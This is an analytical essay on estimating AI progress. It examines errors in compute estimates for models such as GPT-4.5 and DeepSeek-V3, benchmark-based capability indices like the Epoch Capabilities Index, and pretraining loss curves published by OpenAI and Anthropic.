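The components add up to 2.6 instead of 2.5 because of rounding. The middle column of results holds the slope fixed, which is a good approximation when only one model's compute changes. If log compute in the sample has a standard deviation of about 1, changing the compute of one of the 809 models by an order of magnitude shifts the slope by less than 0.01. GPT-4.5's compute therefore has little effect on the slope but a large effect on the frontier conclusion, because it enters that comparison directly.

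The last column needs no approximation, because multiplying all of one developer's compute estimates by the same factor leaves the slope unchanged. In that column, 0.8 log-odds are attributed to OpenAI's methods instead of to compute. Overestimating one company's compute can therefore hide the kind of advantage the study was designed to find.

### Other estimates for GPT-4.5

With the slope fixed at 0.789, compute accounts for the whole gain of 2.5 log-odds if GPT-4.5 used about 10^27.1 FLOP, 80% of the gain if it used 10^26.5, and half if it used 10^25.5. These values can be compared with other estimates of GPT-4.5's compute.

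Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days (both ranges are 10th to 90th percentile). Assuming 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip and 30–50% utilization, combining all the low values and then all the high values gives a range of 9 × 10²⁵ to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even at 100% utilization, 100,000 chips could perform only 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 165 days, about a third of the figure in the MIT data.

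Josh You of Epoch AI says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips. A run of 10^27.6 FLOP over the same length of time would take four times as many, or at least 800,000, and he estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 in total. It would also use eight times as much compute as Grok 4's training run, the largest that Epoch AI knows of.

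Three rougher estimates are also far below 10^27.6. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* cites estimates of about ten times GPT-4's compute, but warns that they don't rest on any released numbers. Ten times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses an illustrative pretraining cost of around $200 million, which would buy 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the rental price and utilization assumed earlier. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, inferred from benchmark scores.

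| Basis of the estimate | Log compute | Compute's contribution | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure in the MIT data | 27.6 | 2.9 | 115% |
| Chips and time, high values | 26.9 | 2.3 | 92% |
| Ten times GPT-4 | 26.3 | 1.9 | 75% |
| Cost of $200 million | 26.2 | 1.8 | 70% |
| Chips and time, low values | 26.0 | 1.6 | 64% |
| Benchmark scores | 25.8 | 1.5 | 59% |

Compute accounts for more than half of the gain under every estimate. None of the alternative estimates supports the claim that it accounts for more than 100%, and whether its share reaches 80% depends on where the true value falls in the hardware range.

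The benchmark estimate deserves little weight here because using it would be circular. The MIT regression can produce a similar figure by itself. It gives GPT-4.5 a model effect 1.3 log-odds below that of Llama 2 70B, as if only 1/45 of GPT-4.5's compute had been useful. Lowering the compute estimate enough to remove that gap would put GPT-4.5 at 10^25.9 or 10^26 FLOP. This agrees with the benchmark estimate, but only because both methods infer compute from the scores.

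### How the guesses were made

Alan D. Thompson (2026), who runs LifeArchitect.AI and is not the Thompson of the MIT study, says he estimates the size of closed models from prices, benchmark results, the developer's chip supply, comparisons with open-weight models, rumours and private information. His estimates have wide margins, so a stated size of two trillion parameters means roughly one to three trillion.

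Thompson estimates the number of training tokens from the parameter estimate and a typical ratio of tokens to parameters, then refines the result with other evidence. Without that refinement, an error that doubled the parameter estimate would also double the token estimate and so quadruple the compute estimate.

One of the benchmarks he considers is MMLU-Pro, which is also the outcome in the MIT regression. A model that scores surprisingly well may therefore receive a higher compute figure, which is the capability-dependent error described above. But that error can't be the main problem with GPT-4.5, because its recorded compute is far higher than you would expect from its score.

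Confusing total with active parameters is a more likely explanation. The *Models Table* on Thompson's website counts the total parameters of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. It currently lists GPT-4.5 at 4.5 trillion. If all of these were active, 10^27.6 FLOP would be enough to train on almost 150 trillion tokens, more than four times the 33 trillion that Thompson lists for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026. If only an eighth were active, training on the same number of tokens would take 10^26.7 FLOP, which is within the range that Epoch AI's hardware figures imply. OpenAI hasn't published the architecture, so this explanation is a conjecture.

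Thompson estimated that xAI's Grok 3 had three trillion total parameters months before the company's chief executive gave the same number. He also got Grok 4's total right, partly because xAI had said the model was an upgrade of Grok 3 with more post-training. Neither result tests his estimates of active parameters or training tokens, which are also needed to calculate compute.

### The check without the guessed models

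Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the LifeArchitect.AI figures are very uncertain, but they consider using them better than leaving out important frontier models. They repeat the analysis without the 16 models and report that compute remains the main source of progress at the frontier.

With GPT-4.5 gone, the endpoint of the frontier comparison is DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with a corrected score of 73.2%. Its compute in the MIT data is 10^25.8 FLOP. DeepSeek (2024) reports that the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and that pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens. The two ways of counting give

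6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion = 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10^25.8

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10^24.5

The MIT figure matches the calculation with total parameters, which overstates the model's compute 18-fold. DeepSeek's hardware figures confirm that it is too high. Pretraining took 2.664 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which have a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 8-bit numbers. Even at peak speed throughout, the chips would have performed 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a third of the MIT figure. To perform the smaller figure of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have averaged 17% of their 8-bit peak, or about 35% of their 16-bit peak, which is plausible.

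The published breakdown for this check also has an arithmetic problem. A rise from 30.2% to 73.2% is a gain of 1.8 log-odds, but the printed total is 2.5, the same as for GPT-4.5, and the printed components add up to 1.2. The last two columns below are recalculations that don't appear in the study. They keep its slope, shared progress and developer effect, and adjust the model effect to account for the difference.

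| Component of the gain, in log-odds | As printed | With the total implied by the scores | With active parameters as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Shared progress | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Developer | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Model | −0.7 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Total | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Compute's share of the gain falls from about 80% to about a quarter. Shared progress and whatever made DeepSeek-V3 better than its developer's average each account for more. Compute would account for half the gain only if the model had used 10^25.1 FLOP, nearly four times the correct figure. DeepSeek published both the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens, so an error that large is very unlikely.

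The check therefore doesn't support the frontier conclusion, because it removes GPT-4.5's doubtful compute figure but relies on a wrong one for DeepSeek-V3. It doesn't refute the conclusion for GPT-4.5 either, because the two comparisons end with very different models. DeepSeek-V3 may be unusually efficient. When Epoch AI tested its benchmark method on models with known compute, the largest error it listed was for DeepSeek-V3's predecessor, DeepSeek-V2, whose compute the method overestimated 4.6-fold. DeepSeek also used one of its R1 reasoning models to teach DeepSeek-V3 during post-training, so some of the 0.9 log-odds may come from compute spent on another model.

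If the data also count total parameters for other mixture-of-experts models, their compute is too high, and the slope and every developer effect need refitting. The developers of those models would look less efficient than they are. If every DeepSeek model in the data had the same 18-fold error, correcting them would raise DeepSeek's developer effect from 0.28 to about 1.3, close to Nvidia's 1.4, the highest in the study. Mertens and colleagues have published their data and code, so anyone can do this refit.

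### A flatter slope among larger models

Mertens and colleagues also fit the regression separately to the major developers' models below and above the median compute, with 61 models in each half. The slope is 1.10 for the lower half and 0.47 for the upper half. The slopes differ by about 2.4 standard errors, but the standard errors are uncertain because there are so few developers.

Errors in the compute estimates could explain the flatter slope, because they shrink a fitted slope towards zero. All the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are in the upper half, so most of the guessed values are probably there too. If the true slope were 1.10 in both halves, the reliability ratio in the upper half would have to be 0.43. If true compute has a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude among models of the same developer and period, the errors would need a standard deviation of 0.58 orders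 of magnitude, similar to those in Epoch AI's "Likely" class.

But that would have to be the typical error across all 61 models. If only the 16 guesses contained errors, and all 16 were in the upper half, the standard deviation of those errors would have to be 1.13, giving a 90% interval of more than a factor of 70 in either direction. That is wider than the interval for Epoch AI's "Speculative" class. Mixture-of-experts models could account for much of the error that the guesses don't. If a quarter of the models in the upper half had compute figures 18 times too high, regardless of their true compute, this alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.55.

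Models could also be approaching the highest score the test allows. The logit corrects for a ceiling of 100%, but wrong answer keys or ambiguous questions could make the real ceiling lower. If it were 90%, an improvement from 50% to 84.6% would be 2.5 log-odds on a scale adjusted to that ceiling, but only 1.7 on the ordinary logit scale. Mertens and colleagues got similar results with two differently shaped curves, but both rise to 100%, so they don't test for a lower ceiling.

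Or the returns to compute may really diminish for larger models. The researchers find no statistically significant change in the slope over time, but the slope could still vary with the size of the training run.

These explanations affect the frontier conclusion differently. Suppose GPT-4.5 used 10^26.4 FLOP, near the middle of the hardware range. With a slope of 0.789, compute accounts for 78% of the gain since Llama 2 70B. If a real bend makes the slope 0.47 over the whole range between the two models, the share is 46%. Correcting GPT-4.5's compute or flattening the slope would not bring the share below half by itself, but doing both would. However, if errors in compute caused the flat slope, using 0.47 with a corrected compute figure would count the same errors twice, and the right slope would be higher.

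### The choice of endpoint

The conclusion about frontier progress depends on which models the comparison includes, as well as on their compute. Mertens and colleagues leave out reasoning models, which use extra compute while answering. When they add ten such models, frontier progress depends less on training compute, though it remains the largest factor.

GPT-5 shows why the exclusion matters. In September 2025, Epoch AI judged that OpenAI had very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. Epoch AI attributes this to new post-training methods, which it estimates can reduce the pretraining needed for a given performance about tenfold. A comparison that ended with GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.5 would show a larger gain on those tasks with less compute, whatever the exact figure for either model.

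The study's finding that small models became much more efficient is more reliable, because it depends mainly on open-weight models with published sizes and training data. Changing the estimate of GPT-4.5's compute by a factor of a hundred would barely affect it. One of the comparisons behind the finding is between Google's Flan-UL2, trained with 10^23.1 FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B, trained with 10^21.4 FLOP. Minitron scored slightly higher with about a fiftieth of the compute.

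## Capability indices built from benchmarks

Anyone with access to a model can test it on benchmarks, so a capability index can include frontier models whose training compute is undisclosed. Forecasters can use the index as the outcome that a scaling curve predicts, as in the invented example. They can also use it in place of compute to predict results on a harder test.

### From benchmark scores to an index

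Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so no single test can rank every model on a long scaling curve. Capability indices get around this with item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who took different exams. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = σ( α × ( C − D ) )

Here σ is the sigmoid, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The expected score is 50% when capability equals difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4 points.

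| | WeirdML, slope 0.08 | ARC-AGI, slope 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of a model at 140 points | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score of a model at 150 points | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models near its difficulty more sharply, but WeirdML stays informative over a wider range.

The analyst observes only the scores and estimates each model's capability C and each benchmark's difficulty D and slope α together. This is possible because some models have taken several tests, which links the tests to one another. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. Model P scores 73% on the easier one, model R scores 50% on the harder one, and model Q scores 88% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one. On the logit scale, P's capability is 1 unit above the easier benchmark's difficulty, and Q's is 2 units above it. Q's capability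 is also 1 unit below the harder benchmark's difficulty, and R's is equal to it. R is therefore 2 units more capable than P, although they never took the same test. This comparison depends heavily on Q's scores. If Q had scored 12% on the harder test, the gap between P and R would be 3 units.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula by least squares to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Even so, only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score, so comparisons between distant models often rest on a few links like Q.

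Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted benchmark scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every slope. Because the benchmark data therefore can't determine the scale, Ho and colleagues set it by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

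They then compared the index with METR's task lengths, known as time horizons. They fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models METR had tested, and checked it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the individual benchmarks that had enough data. Each additional unit of capability corresponds to a time horizon about 40 times as long.

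The index clearly measures something that isn't specific to one benchmark, but this test is easier than a forecast. Ho and colleagues chose the test models at random, so most of them fell between models used to fit the line. Both measures also rise with release date, so they would correlate to some extent even if they captured different abilities.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and its revision

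Epoch AI applies the same formula to regularly updated data in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which used 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. One unit on Ho and colleagues' scale equals about 23 ECI points.

The anchors are arbitrary, but they don't affect estimates of algorithmic efficiency. If Epoch AI had put the two models 10 points apart instead of 20, the compute coefficient b and the date coefficient d would both be half as large, and d/b would be the same.

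In November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method for estimating the index. It now generates thousands of plausible sets of values instead of finding the single set that best fits the benchmark scores. The average across these sets is the published score, and their spread gives a 90% interval. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the change gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. For example, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate a 72% probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The revision moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average, so it should make little difference to a scaling curve.

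The two anchor models' scores are fixed, so they have no uncertainty. If GPT-5 did better on several benchmarks by chance, its score would still be 150, and the other models' scores would shift instead. Every interval therefore describes a model's position relative to the anchors.

The new method also lets some benchmarks be noisier than others. If μ is a model's expected score, Epoch AI assumes that its actual score has a standard deviation of

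2 × s × √( μ × (1 − μ) )

where s is the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50%. The noise shrinks towards 0% and 100%, but the sigmoid flattens faster, so extreme scores are still less informative about capability. Suppose s is 10 percentage points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI. A single score then measures capability with a standard deviation of 1.9 index points if the expected score is 50%, and 4.4 points if it is 95%. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* uses one noise level for all scores on a benchmark and finds a steeper increase. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, its uncertainty grows from 0.75 points at a score of 50% to 4 points at 95%.

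Perfect scores cause a separate problem because Epoch AI models scores with a beta distribution, which can't produce exactly 100%. Epoch AI therefore changes perfect scores to 99.9% before fitting. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) objects that the results depend on this choice. A score influences the mean of a fitted beta distribution through its logit, which is 6.9 at 99.9% and 9.2 at 99.99%. A small change in the cut-off can therefore change the estimates, especially for the strongest models, which have the most perfect scores. However, Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for every model, so no model's position depends on perfect scores alone.

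### The index as the outcome

Random error in the index adds little scatter to a scaling curve. Epoch AI's 90% intervals are 133.0 to 138.0 for OpenAI's o1-mini and 145.3 to 148.5 for o3, which correspond to standard deviations of about 1.5 and 1.0 points. If the scores of models with equal compute already have a standard deviation of 5 points, an error of 1.5 points raises it to only 5.2.

Shared errors are more of a concern. Models released around the same time tend to be tested on the same benchmarks, so an error in one benchmark's estimated difficulty shifts many of their scores in the same direction. The earlier sample was split evenly between open-weight models averaging 10²⁴ FLOP and closed models averaging 10²⁶, with a spread of 0.5 orders of magnitude in each group. If the closed models' scores in that sample are all 3 points too high, the slope rises from 10 to 11.2.

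The newest benchmarks are a likely source of such errors. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks because most models still score close to zero on them. A score of 2% puts a model 19 points below the benchmark's difficulty if the slope is 0.21, but 49 points below if the slope is 0.08, and low scores alone aren't enough to determine which slope is right. The first models to do well on the benchmark may then be rated too highly until enough others score in the middle range to correct the difficulty estimate.

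Faulty questions lower a test's real ceiling, which has the opposite effect at the top of the scale. If the ceiling is 90% and the slope is 0.21, the formula places even a model that has mastered the subject only about 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty. Harder benchmarks with few errors can make up for this if the model has been tested on them.

Developers can also train models specifically to do well on popular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that this is more common among open-weight models. That difference would flatten a scaling curve, because open-weight models make up most of the lower end. If such training added 3 points to every open-weight score in the sample above, the slope would fall from 10 to 8.8. If the practice instead spread among all developers and raised scores by half a point a year, the date coefficient would rise from 5 to 5.5, and the implied yearly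 efficiency gain from 3.2-fold to 3.5-fold.

Developers may also report only their better results. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running its own evaluations and collecting results from independent leaderboards. Even when a benchmark is run fairly, a high score may not mean that a model can do ordinary work well. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its staff's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met its standard for an employee.

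A model's score also depends on how long it reasons before answering. In Epoch AI's data from late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with a large reasoning budget. On a curve that rises 10 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, that difference corresponds to 2.8 times the compute, although the model's training compute is the same in both cases. An analyst who uses scores without extended reasoning for older models and with it for newer ones will attribute the gain from reasoning to release date.

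### The index in place of compute

The main method for using benchmark scores as the regressor comes from Ruan and colleagues, who call the resulting relations observational scaling laws. The first principal component of their benchmark results, which rises linearly with log compute within each family, also predicts results on harder tasks:

logit(score on the harder task) = u + v × component

Here u and v are constants fitted to the models evaluated on both kinds of test. Models from different families with the same value of the component tend to perform similarly on the harder task, so one curve can fit models from many developers, including those that disclose no compute. Ruan and colleagues used this approach to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent on multi-step tasks from its scores on simpler benchmarks.

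Forecasting a future model's score takes another step, because the model has no benchmark results yet. The analyst first projects the index from compute or release date, then converts the projected index into a score on the harder task. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) backtests six methods on 38 models, some with this intermediate step and some without. For frontier models, it uses release date to predict a chess-style rating based on human votes, then uses that rating to predict the benchmark score.

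"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, and that agents with little customization would solve 54%. It warned that these forecasts might be too low because the method didn't account for recent gains from longer reasoning. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, about six points below the forecast for the best agents. One close forecast doesn't validate both the projected rating and its conversion to a benchmark score, because errors in the two steps can offset each other.

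When the index is the regressor, its error biases the estimated slope toward zero, though much less than error in guessed compute does. If the index error has a standard deviation of 1.2 points and the models' true capabilities have a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability is 0.99. Among frontier models, whose capabilities might have a standard deviation of only 3 points, it falls to 0.86. Suppose those frontier models average 20% on a harder benchmark, where the true slope is 0.21 logits per index point. If the index rises by 13.2 points, the score should reach 80%, but the attenuated slope predicts 73%.

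Whether to correct the slope depends on where the index value comes from. The flatter, uncorrected line is better for predicting how an existing model will do on a new test, because that model's index score contains the same kind of error as the scores used to fit the line. A value projected from a long trend contains much less random error, so the corrected slope is more appropriate.

The analyst should also remove the harder benchmark from the index before fitting the line. Suppose an index weights seven benchmarks equally, the noise in each has a standard deviation of 5 points, and true capability has a standard deviation of 3 points. An index of the other six benchmarks explains 18% of the variance in the seventh. If the index includes the seventh, it appears to explain 37%, because a lucky result on that benchmark raises both its score and the index.

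### From the index back to compute

Converting an index score back into compute gives effective compute, and using that to fit a scaling curve would be circular. Effective compute can also be far from actual compute. In Epoch AI's late-2025 data, GPT-4.5 scores 136.5 and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scores 136.2, so any conversion based on the index alone would give them almost the same compute. But the hardware estimates of GPT-4.5's compute are 27 to 210 times the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3.

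The conversion still provides a useful unit of capability. Ruan and colleagues make their scores easier to interpret by expressing each one as the compute that a reference family of models would have needed to reach it.

### One number or several

Using a single index assumes that a model better at one kind of task is also better at the others. Ho and colleagues checked this by comparing actual benchmark results with their formula's predictions. On average, the predictions explain 81% of the variance for benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% for those with more than 25.

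The remaining errors differ by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes more for programming and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images.

They also cite Greg Burnham's 2025 principal component analysis of much the same data, in which two components explain most of the variance. The first corresponds roughly to general capability. Burnham calls the second "Claudiness". It combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a pattern common among Claude models.

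General and domain-specific indices can rank the leading models differently. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led the general index with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, while Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering benchmarks alone. Astra scored 170 on mathematics. The software scores are a better basis for forecasting automated programming, even though they rest on fewer benchmarks.

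In a scaling regression, a developer's specialties mostly become part of its developer effect. This is harmless if the mix of benchmarks stays the same, but if new benchmarks increasingly test programming, developers that specialize in it will seem to be getting more out of their compute. The weight of each skill is also partly arbitrary. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its weight, even with the same questions.

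An index could give each model several ability scores instead of one, but estimating them requires more data than outsiders have. A Bayesian extension of the ECI estimates four abilities per model, which correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agentic tasks and older question-answering tests. It predicts scores left out of the fit better than a single number does. But only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated fits produced different sets of abilities unless further assumptions were added. One such assumption is that each release in a product line tends to improve on the last.

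Even with these assumptions, four of ten runs placed some older and smaller models differently on the agentic scale. The benchmarks that mainly define the question-answering scale had no results for models newer than mid-2024, so the assumptions determined where recent models fell on it, and a scaling curve for that ability would have no real data at the frontier.

### The spacing of the scale

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The strongest reason to doubt this is that the spacing between scores depends on the assumed shape of the sigmoid. Suppose four models, each trained with ten times as much compute as the one before, score 12%, 50%, 88% and 98% on a benchmark. The table shows how many points the step from each model to the next is worth under three common sigmoids, with the middle step set to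 10.

| Assumed curve | 12% to 50% | 50% to 88% | 88% to 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, as in the ECI | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Cumulative normal | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Complementary log-log, which is asymmetrical | 15 | 10 | 5.5 |

The returns to compute look almost constant under the logistic curve and fall by nearly two-thirds under the asymmetrical one. The models rank in the same order under all three curves.

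Overlapping benchmarks reduce the ambiguity, because a model near the ceiling of one test can be in the middle range of a harder one. But this works only if the benchmarks' curves differ only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores can be used to rank the models but not to measure the distances between them. Benchmark designers also aim new tests at the current frontier, so a change in the kind of tests they write could look like a change in the pace of progress.

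A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* replies that, if AI progress is linear, the ECI is much more likely to be linear than the logarithm of METR's time horizon, because the ECI uses more data from more varied tests. Varied tests make the ECI's ranking of models more trustworthy, but they don't establish that equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability.

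A better reply is that some conclusions don't depend on the spacing. The yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is the compute saved while capability stays the same, so it depends only on which models are equally capable. Suppose that

capability = f( b × log10(compute) + d × date )

where f is any function that always increases. A model released a year later can then match an earlier one with d/b orders of magnitude less compute, whatever f is. A regression can still get this ratio wrong if it fits a straight line on a scale where the relation bends. But the ratio itself is the same on every scale.

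Claims about acceleration depend on the scale. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. Models at 120, 130 and 140 points might therefore have time horizons of 15 minutes, one hour and four hours. Their improvement would be steady in points but accelerating in hours.

Epoch AI finds that the frontier on the ECI has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The two rates would be equal only if a point at the top of the scale represented less than half as much progress as a point further down. Choosing a different curve for all the benchmarks probably wouldn't change the scale that much, because models throughout the range have some scores in the middle of the curve. A difference in curve shape between older and newer benchmarks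 could have a larger effect.

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether an index could reveal an acceleration soon after it began. With moderate noise, their method detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months. But when the simulated progress didn't accelerate, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The simulations also gave every benchmark the curve that the method assumes, so they don't test whether the spacing is right.

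Even on an agreed scale, past results may fit several trends. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits a Bayesian item response model to METR's task results, using four shapes for progress over time. All four fit the existing data about equally well but produce very different forecasts.

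## Pretraining loss as a substitute for compute

A developer that keeps its training compute secret may still publish its models' pretraining loss, which is their average error in predicting the next token before any later training. Loss falls when a developer uses more compute or uses it more efficiently, so it reflects effective compute. Developers can measure loss directly, whereas outsiders have to estimate compute. OpenAI and Anthropic published loss curves for their frontier models in late 2026, and these show how far loss can replace undisclosed compute figures.

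### Calculating loss

A base model is a model that has finished pretraining but has had no later training. To measure its loss, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, the developer gives it a text and looks up the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Then

loss = average of −ln( probability of the actual next token )

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 40% has a loss of 0.92. Researchers also call this loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

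Loss can be measured much more precisely than undisclosed compute can be estimated. If per-token losses have a standard deviation of 2, the average over a million test tokens has a standard error of 0.002. In Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling law, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies loss by 0.89. On that curve, an error of 0.002 at a loss of 0.9 corresponds to 0.02 orders of magnitude of compute, compared with 0.30 for the compute estimates Epoch AI classes as "Confident". The real error in loss is larger than 0.002 because tokens from the same file are not independent.

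Converting loss into effective compute is much less precise, because it requires a curve. Some of any text is unpredictable even for a perfect model, so a more realistic formula than the 2020 one adds a floor E:

loss = E + ( C₀ / C )^α

Suppose the loss floor E is 0.5. Lowering the loss from 0.9 to 0.8 removes a quarter of the loss above the floor, while lowering it from 0.7 to 0.6 removes half. The second improvement takes 2.4 times as many orders of magnitude of effective compute, although both lower the loss by 0.1. Outsiders know neither E nor α for a closed developer's test set.

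### OpenAI's loss curve

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a metric for comparing developers and setting shared safety standards. He acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's own figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stands. The data cover 13 base models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's internal codebase. Private code makes a better test than public text, which may appear in the training data. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that OpenAI had already relied on its internal code for this reason when developing GPT-4.5.

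*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that OpenAI has since gone below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The small drop in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 corresponds to a rise in the typical probability of the correct token from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

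Two days later, METR published Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), which fits the trend with two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), other ways of fitting the trend give an acceleration of four to ten times.

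### How solid the break is

With at most 13 models, the ratio of 7.1 is less certain than the existence of a break. If five models are spread evenly over the nine months after the break and each deviates from the trend by about 0.01, the later slope has a standard error of only 0.017. But the ratio divides that slope by the early one, which is so small that a slight error in it changes the ratio a lot. The acceleration is 5.8-fold if the early decline was really 0.027 a year, and 9.2-fold if it was 0.017.

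A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could have distorted the early slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. If the new tokenizer puts more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, so loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. If the new tokens held 5% more text, GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904 would be 0.861 in the old units, and its improvement on GPT-4 would be about 0.05 instead of almost nothing. Spreading this correction over the years before 2026 would raise the early decline to roughly 0.033 a year and reduce the acceleration to a factor of between four and five. This correction wouldn't remove the break unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again in 2026.

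Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small. Since every model was tested on the same files, an unusual choice of files shifts all the losses similarly and affects the trend less than the level. A bigger concern is that the test contains only code. Raschka lists the share of code in the training data among the things developers adjust. If OpenAI raised that share in 2026, loss on code would fall faster than loss on other text.

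The break may also be real but temporary. The forum user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. The loss figures are compatible with this. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, and that GPT-5.5 only matched GPT-4.5. The flat stretch came partly from OpenAI's choice of which models to release, since it trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at 0.76 in late 2026, loss fell by about 0.04 a year, roughly twice the early rate and a quarter of the recent one. If gw is right, that average is a better guide to the long run than the recent rate of 0.156.

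### Equal loss, different capability

On 4 December, Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for instance in forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists his examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140. The scores are on AECI, a variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index. For OpenAI's models, the figures are:

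| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

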